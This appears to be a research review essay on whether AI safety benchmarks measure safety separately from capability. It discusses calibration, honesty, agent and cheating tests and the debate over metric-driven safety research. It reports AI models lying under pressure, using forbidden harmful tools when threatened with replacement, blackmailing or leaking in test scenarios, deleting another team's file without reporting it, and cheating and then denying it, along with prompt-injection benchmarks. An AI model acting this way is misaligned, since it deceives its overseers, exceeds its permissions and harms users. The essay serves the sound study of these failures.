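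The figure of "about half" depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. GPQA's questions were written for experiments in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. These experiments measure how much a method helps the supervisor get at the truth. A model's unaided score on the questions does not measure this, so its correlation with capability is unsurprising. Ren and colleagues reply that much work called scalable oversight now simply tries to improve models' performance in mathematics and question answering. That may be a fair criticism of the research, but it doesn't show that GPQA failed as a safety test.

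### How one score can mix safety with accuracy

Calibration is the study's detailed example of how a safety measure can turn into a capability measure. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A common measure of calibration is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

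Consider three models, each of which always states the same confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration part | Accuracy part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B | 90% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| C | 95% | 80% | 0.0225 | 0.0475 | 0.07 |

The Brier score is the sum of two parts. The calibration part is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which for C is (0.95 − 0.80)² = 0.0225. The other part is accuracy times the error rate, which for C is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and it shrinks as a model approaches perfect accuracy. A and B are equally accurate, so the better-calibrated of the two correctly gets the better score. But C scores better than both because it gets more answers right, even though its confidence is the furthest from its accuracy.

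For this reason, Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing calibration methods on a single model but reject it for comparing different models. Across the chat models, its correlation with accuracy on MMLU was 95.5%. They recommend using only the square root of its calibration part, which would be 0 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.15 for C. This is the measure with the 20.1% correlation in the earlier table. It correlated more strongly with accuracy on two other datasets, at 38.6% and 47.9%, and the second figure is above the study's threshold for "low".

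### The recommendations and the "bitter lesson"

Ren and colleagues recommend that people who introduce a safety benchmark report its capabilities correlation. They also recommend trying to design benchmarks with low correlations, for example by measuring calibration separately from accuracy. Finally, they say developers should not claim to have made a model safer unless they have made differential progress.

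A milder remedy would be to keep the existing benchmarks and agree to test safety methods only on a fixed model, so that greater capability can't affect the comparison. Ren and colleagues doubt that such agreements last once a benchmark becomes popular. Early research on whether image classifiers stay accurate on blurred or noisy pictures used measures that controlled for general accuracy, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. A benchmark that controls for capability in its scoring rule does not rely on researchers to keep to an agreement.

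Ren and colleagues base their advice on what researchers should work on partly on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton observed that methods that can exploit more computing power repeatedly outperform methods tuned to a fixed amount of it. Ren and colleagues infer that safety research should prioritise measures that are not highly correlated with scale. If larger models will become more truthful anyway, techniques for making today's models truthful will soon be obsolete. Sycophancy and hazardous knowledge, which got worse with capability, deserve the effort more. adamk and colleagues add that safety researchers may have only a small amount of computing power once AI systems do most AI research, and should not use it on goals that amount to making models smarter.

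Researchers who follow this advice look for a safety property that doesn't improve with capability, then try to find a training method that makes it do so. Suppose someone invents a method that makes models harder to jailbreak as they become more capable. As developers adopt it, the correlation between capability and scores on jailbreak tests will rise, and researchers can turn to another problem. A high correlation can therefore mean either that a problem was never separate from capability or that someone has largely solved it.

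The argument also assumes that scale will improve models soon enough. A correlation of 80% means that more capable models generally do better on the test, but it doesn't show whether the best ones do well enough. Models could grow more truthful with every generation and still make too many errors when hospitals start to rely on them. Work that brought the improvement forward by a year or two would then be useful, even if scale would have brought it eventually. The argument also doesn't imply that capable models are safer overall, since Ren and colleagues found that dangerous knowledge increases along with the desirable properties.

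### Objections to the method

Commenters on adamk and colleagues' post raised several objections. One, shash42, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, and that developers may have given newer models more safety training. The correlation would then reflect changes in how developers train models, and would be little evidence about the benchmark itself. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, WMDP's strongly negative correlation could turn positive even if its questions stayed the same. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include.

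The study's own data support part of this. Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which have not been trained to act as chatbots. For human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. The prompts were the same, so the difference must come from the models and their training.

In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations do not show causation and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical first step towards learning which problems will persist. Ideally, researchers would compare only models trained in the same way. The paper recommends recalculating the correlations as training methods change. In the post's example of such a change, TruthfulQA scores appeared to depend less on scale among weaker models than they did by 2024, and the same might happen with sycophancy.

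The choice of models matters more because there were so few. If the 26 chat models are treated as independent, the 95% margin around −31.4% runs from about −63% to +8%, so the true relationship could be strongly negative or absent. The margin around TruthfulQA's 81.2% runs from about 61% to 91%, which is firmly positive. The models are not really independent, however, since eight of them are different sizes of Qwen 1.5. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a later study of safety tests for AI agents, found that a correlation changed from −0.64 among 7 models to +0.02 among 18.

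Ren and colleagues report a correlation of −41.8% between ImageNet accuracy and resistance to tiny, calculated changes in an image, but their selection of models probably contributed to this result. Most of the classifiers in that comparison are versions of a few standard designs that researchers had trained to resist such changes to varying degrees. This training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images somewhat, so such a collection will tend to show a trade-off.

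Another reader, nostalgebraist, asked whether the slope matters more than the correlation. If scores on a safety benchmark rose with each more capable model, but only from 60% for the weakest to 62% for the strongest, the rank correlation would be 100%. Yet nobody could advertise a two-point gain as a breakthrough, and a safety method that added ten points would stand out. Safetywashing becomes possible when the score rises a lot with capability. The paper mentions slope, but its tables and recommendations rely on correlation. In reply, adamk largely agreed and said the researchers had focused on correlation to have one standard measure for every benchmark. Anyone who follows the paper's first recommendation would do well to report both correlation and slope.

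As Ren and colleagues say, a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A test that graded models by tossing a coin would have a correlation near zero. The recommendation to design decorrelated benchmarks is therefore subject to Goodhart's law. If reviewers start to reward low correlations, authors can obtain them with noisy or badly written questions. Researchers still have to establish a test's construct validity by other means, because the correlation can only raise the suspicion that the test measures something other than what it is meant to measure.

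### The claim about alignment theory

Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research". adamk and colleagues explain that this criticism applies only to long chains of verbal argument used to draw conclusions about how neural networks behave and what researchers should work on. They do not object to broader speculation about risks, and they credit early theorists with the useful idea of corrigibility, roughly a system's tendency to let people correct it or shut it down.

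The paper gives plausible arguments for and against each area of research, then reports the correlations. For machine ethics, one argument holds that smarter systems will naturally be more moral, and another that a system can understand morality without caring about it. The correlations differ between benchmarks within the same area, which neither side's arguments would have led a researcher to expect.

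This is good evidence that a verbal argument is not enough to show that a benchmark measures something other than capability. It is much weaker evidence about the theory, because the researchers did not ask any theorists to predict the correlations in advance, and Hendrycks wrote the arguments on both sides. The paper itself relies on intuition in one area. It omits the debate over dangerous knowledge because the correlation is "obviously" negative, and the data do show a negative correlation.

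Many of the theorists' claims also concern systems that did not exist in 2024. One is that a highly capable system might keep its skills in a new situation while pursuing a goal its makers did not intend. The finding that better models score higher on MT-Bench is not evidence for or against this claim, because MT-Bench tests whether people would like a model's answers in ordinary conversation. Ren and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that, if such dangerous cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. A theorist could accept every correlation in the paper and conclude that the benchmarks are flawed.

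*What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, shares the study's worry about capability research being relabelled as safety research but draws the opposite lesson about theory. It argues that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. Its main evidence is that researchers who wanted to make AI safer developed methods for training language models on human feedback, and those methods went into ChatGPT, which drew many billions of dollars into the field. The essay blames the turn towards practical, experimental work inside AI companies, where it was easy to find a safety reason for almost any project. Its author now places more hope in theoretical research on the nature of intelligence, for which nobody has a benchmark.

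## Whether safety can be pursued by climbing a score

Researchers who want to improve safety by raising a score need tests that a model won't pass simply by being larger. Several have since tried to build such tests, starting with tests of honesty.

### Separating honesty from accuracy

A model that knows more facts does better on TruthfulQA, but it may still say something false when it has a reason to. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and that the speaker wants others to accept. It takes a model's belief to be the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say something false. Its three-step test uses 1,500 examples, each about a fact that anyone can check.

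1. **Apply pressure.** A prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement that would look better with a different figure.
2. **Find the belief.** The researchers ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions, to check that the answers are consistent.
3. **Compare.** A second language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program checks whether the claim made under pressure contradicts the belief.

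The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A model that gives this figure when asked neutrally is accurate, but it is dishonest if it writes a press statement putting the rate below 5%. If the model believed the lower figure, the same statement would be honest, though inaccurate.

Grok 2 lied on 63% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). Ren, Agarwal and colleagues also found that simple methods, such as adjusting a model's internal activity, made models somewhat more honest. A safety researcher would want a target like this, because the score improves with work on honesty but not with scale.

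However, the honesty score is 100% minus the share of examples on which the model lies, and evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model that dodged every awkward question would get a perfect score. Examples on which the model has no consistent belief don't count as lies either, which may favour weaker models. If a stronger model has firm beliefs on 90 facts out of 100 and a weaker one on 50, and each lies about 40% of the facts on which it has a firm belief, they tell 36 and 20 lies and score 64% and 80%. This could explain some of the negative correlation between honesty scores and computing power. Counting lies only among the examples with a clear belief and a clear answer would remove the effect.

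### Testing what a model does under pressure

*PropensityBench* separates ability from inclination by giving the model two tools for the same job, a safe one and a harmful one. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. Using it takes no special skill, so the choice should reflect what the model tends to do. The safe tool then returns an error every time, and the model receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, with threats such as a tighter deadline or being replaced. The model fails if it ever uses the harmful tool.

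The 12 models failed in 18.6% of scenarios on average without pressure and in 46.9% with it. Under pressure, OpenAI's o3 had the lowest failure rate, at 10.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 79%. When the researchers asked the models whether the harmful tool was allowed, they answered that it was not in over 99% of cases, so a test of whether they knew the rules would have given them all nearly perfect scores.

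The correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on Chatbot Arena comes from these 12 models. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.50 to +0.64, even if the models are independent. An interval this wide gives little support to the claim that capability is "largely decoupled" from safety, so the claim rests mainly on the design of the test.

### An audit of four tests for agents

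Wang and colleagues audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In R-Judge, a model labels records of an agent's behavior as safe or unsafe. The other three test the model's own actions. InjecAgent and AgentDojo hide hostile instructions in material that the agent reads, and AgentHarm gives it harmful tasks. The audit covered up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, but only five had AgentDojo results.

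R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of a model's "unsafe" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that it catches. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. Of R-Judge's 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that labels everything "unsafe" without reading it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its score is

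F1 = (2 × 0.527 × 1) / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than this, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five can tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. The model o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records but missed nearly half of the unsafe ones, and scored only 0.702. A team could raise this score by training a model to label every record unsafe, which would make it useless as a monitor. Such a model would get only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records.

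The choice of scoring rule also affects whether R-Judge looks like a test of capability. Across 20 models, the correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that models labeled safe. A benchmark's correlation with capabilities can therefore change with the scoring rule.

The three benchmarks with enough results ranked the same 18 models differently. In this selection, higher is always safer.

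| Model | R-Judge: safe records cleared | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: harmful work not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 32% | 89% |
| o3-mini | 97% | 87% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 79% | 94% | 42% |
| Mistral-Large | 50% | 81% | 24% |

Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and was the worst at clearing safe records. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so this small model may have scored well partly because it failed at tasks it attempted. That would be the reverse of safetywashing, since a lack of capability would be mistaken for safety, and the score would get worse as the model became more capable.

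### Correlations from a handful of models

With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm scores and clearing safe records, which looked to them like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. They then drew random groups of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would correlate this strongly about as often.

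With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 18 models the threshold is about 0.47, and with 40 it is about 0.31. These thresholds hold only if the models are independent, and leaving out a single developer moved the 18-model correlation to anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer.

Correlations across larger groups of models can be unstable too. Wang and colleagues placed models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Among 21 models, the correlation between capability and good behaviour was −0.44, meaning that more capable models tended to behave worse. When the researchers added newer models, bringing the total to 40, the correlation was −0.16. The uncertainty about this change is large enough to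 include no change, so the result doesn't show that newer models have broken the pattern, though it does show that −0.44 was a poor basis for a general rule.

This problem especially affects people who design benchmarks, because they often try a new test on about a dozen models. If they find almost no correlation between the test and capability, and advertise the two as independent, results from the next dozen models may contradict them. They should at least publish the correlation's margin of error and the list of models.

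### Whether there is one "safety" to climb

Climbing a single score makes sense if the things people call safety rise and fall together. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) checked this using the Safetywashing study's data on nine benchmarks that had low correlations with capability, including tests of sycophancy, social bias, calibration and resistance to jailbreaks. Most of the nine had very low correlations with one another, though the three jailbreak tests were closely correlated.

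Noisy tests would also produce low correlations, but noise probably doesn't explain the similar disagreement in Wang and colleagues' audit. When they randomly split the questions in each of the three main benchmarks in half, the two halves gave almost identical rankings of the models. Tests of the same behaviour can also agree with each other, even though tests of different behaviours mostly don't. In the audit, AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, which both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for capability.

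Eshuijs and colleagues then tested whether the benchmarks predict how a model will behave after further training. They trained 11 small chat models with rewards from simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful choices such as taking up smoking, and measured how much each model learned to exploit those users. Larger models exploited users less in therapy settings, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation, but more in general advice (+0.81) and political discussion (+0.72). Most of the safety benchmarks predicted none of this. Models that scored well on the sycophancy test exploited users much less in general advice (−0.87), but not in therapy (+0.31). The models were small, the users were simulated, and correlations across 11 models are fragile, as the audit showed. Still, a developer could not have relied on one safety score to choose which model to train.

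Researchers can climb several safety scores separately, but to combine them into one, they must decide how much each kind of harm counts. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 grade harms by severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their grades.

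Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so its failure rates were 2.2% and 15.2%. In a collection of real conversations, 0.05% of messages concerned self-harm and 5.93% were sexual. The formula therefore gives about 11 expected failures on self-harm and 9,000 on sexual content for every million messages of all kinds. (Yu and colleagues print a lower figure for sexual content, which does not match their formula.) The failure rate for sexual content is seven times that for self-harm, but the expected number of failures is about 800 times as high. However, a bad answer about self-harm may do far more damage, and no dataset can establish how many failures of one kind are as bad as one of the other.

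The review also found gaps in coverage. Of the 210 benchmarks, 81% test only risks that their makers already identified, and only 34% state which risks they leave out. A developer could top all of these leaderboards and still have no evidence about a danger that nobody thought to test.

### The argument against settling on a metric early

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that the problem is more fundamental than badly made tests.

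1. Benchmarks worked for capability because the criteria for success were fixed before anyone built the system. A photograph either contains a bird or it doesn't, and the rules of Go are settled before play begins. Decades of use then gave researchers confidence that better scores meant real progress.
2. Safety, alignment and interpretability have no such criteria. People have to work them out by deliberation, and they still disagree about what the words mean.
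3. Nobody has therefore established that better scores on today's safety benchmarks bring a safe system closer.
4. When one way of judging research dominates, ideas that don't improve the score struggle to get published or funded, and many disappear.
5. Important ideas often come from work with another purpose, so they must survive for years before anyone knows their value.
6. If researchers agree on a safety metric too early, they may therefore lose the ideas that safety will turn out to need.

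They support the fifth premise with the history of backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors. Its mathematical core appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors, which did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos applied related techniques to neural networks in a 1974 doctoral thesis while trying to model political forecasting. Machine learning researchers widely adopted the method only after 1986. Researchers could not have set a benchmark for backpropagation in advance, because they did not know it was needed.

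The second premise separates safety from capabilities too sharply. Some safety questions, such as whether an agent used a forbidden tool, are as definite as whether a photograph contains a bird, and some capabilities, such as good reasoning, are as hard to define as safety. The premise is much stronger when applied to an overall safety score, because someone has to decide how to weigh one harm against another.

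One objection Lotfi and colleagues answer is that benchmark culture has been extremely successful, producing AlphaFold and modern language models. They accept this but reply that benchmarks "harvested what prior exploration had planted". Neural networks survived two periods of collapsed funding because a few researchers kept working on them when other methods looked better. They add that success with capability is no evidence of success with safety. The reply is reasonable but incomplete. Early AI had plenty of exploration but no common measure of progress, and Koch and Peterson describe it as moving from one disappointment to the next. Safety research could do the same if it gave up shared tests.

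A second objection is that no one can observe the ideas that were lost because of benchmarks, so no evidence could refute the argument. Every example in the paper is an idea that eventually succeeded, and Lotfi and colleagues concede that they can't point to a specific loss. They compare their position to protecting many species without knowing which will prove essential. They also cite evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped widening, though they acknowledge that computing costs and the influence of industry contribute to this. The comparison is a good reason to keep some variety, but it doesn't show how much is needed or how many researchers should leave measurable problems to provide it.

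They propose modest changes. Conferences would keep benchmarks but also accept papers that rank highly on other criteria, such as novelty, and exploratory work would get protected funding for a limited time. They argue that the field may be discarding what it most needs if they are right, and that their proposals would lead to "some inefficiency" if they are wrong. This understates the potential harm, because time spent on other work could matter a great deal if dangerous systems arrive soon and measurable work would have made them safer.

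### What a shared score can do

Lotfi and colleagues themselves concede the usual case for shared tests, which also applies to safety. A graduate student who wants to make models more honest can download MASK's 1,000 public examples, try a method and find out whether it beats the last one. Without such a test, the student would first have to persuade people that there was something to improve.

Shared tests also reveal differences in safety between developers. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that which company made a model accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in how models ranked on avoiding blackmail and leaks, and over half on jailbreaks. This suggests that equally capable models can differ widely in safety, which buyers have little chance of discovering on their own. It does not prove that company policy caused the differences, since the adjustment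 used only two knowledge tests.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, puts such differences on public display. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one case, which Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent had to free space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The rates for four of the models were:

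| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%, a gap far too large to be luck, and a company near the bottom now has a public reason to do better. But a buyer can't tell from an average rate of 8% whether a model cheats occasionally in every scenario or every time in two of the 25. Greater ability may also lower the rate, because a model that can do a task properly has less reason to cheat. Comparing models only on tasks that none of them can complete honestly would help to separate ability from willingness to cheat.

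*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) gives the reason for the test in its title. There is some evidence for this. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Competitors*, reports an Anthropic study from August which found that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Cheating on small tasks may therefore be a useful warning sign, as long as developers don't train models specifically to remove the sign.

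### If developers trained against the tracker

Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers can't train on them, but they could write similar ones and train on those. The measured cheating rate would probably fall, much as training on Chatbot Arena data raised scores on a test that resembled the Arena. This could be because the model had become less willing to cheat anywhere, had learned to avoid only the kinds of cheating that the scenarios cover, or had learned to cheat in ways that the graders miss.

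*PropensityBench* gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. When the researchers gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names but left the warnings unchanged, o4-mini's failure rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Its good behaviour had evidently depended in part on the tools' alarming names. A developer who saw only the first figure would have thought the problem much closer to solved.

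Finding out which of these had happened would require a second test that measures the same tendency in unfamiliar settings and that developers had not trained against. One candidate is the UK AI Security Institute's test of cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the institute tested cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. If a model's rate fell on Gray Swan's tracker but stayed the same on the institute's tasks, its developer would probably have trained it for the tracker. If both rates fell, and the model also became more likely to admit cheating when asked, that would be much better evidence of a safer model.
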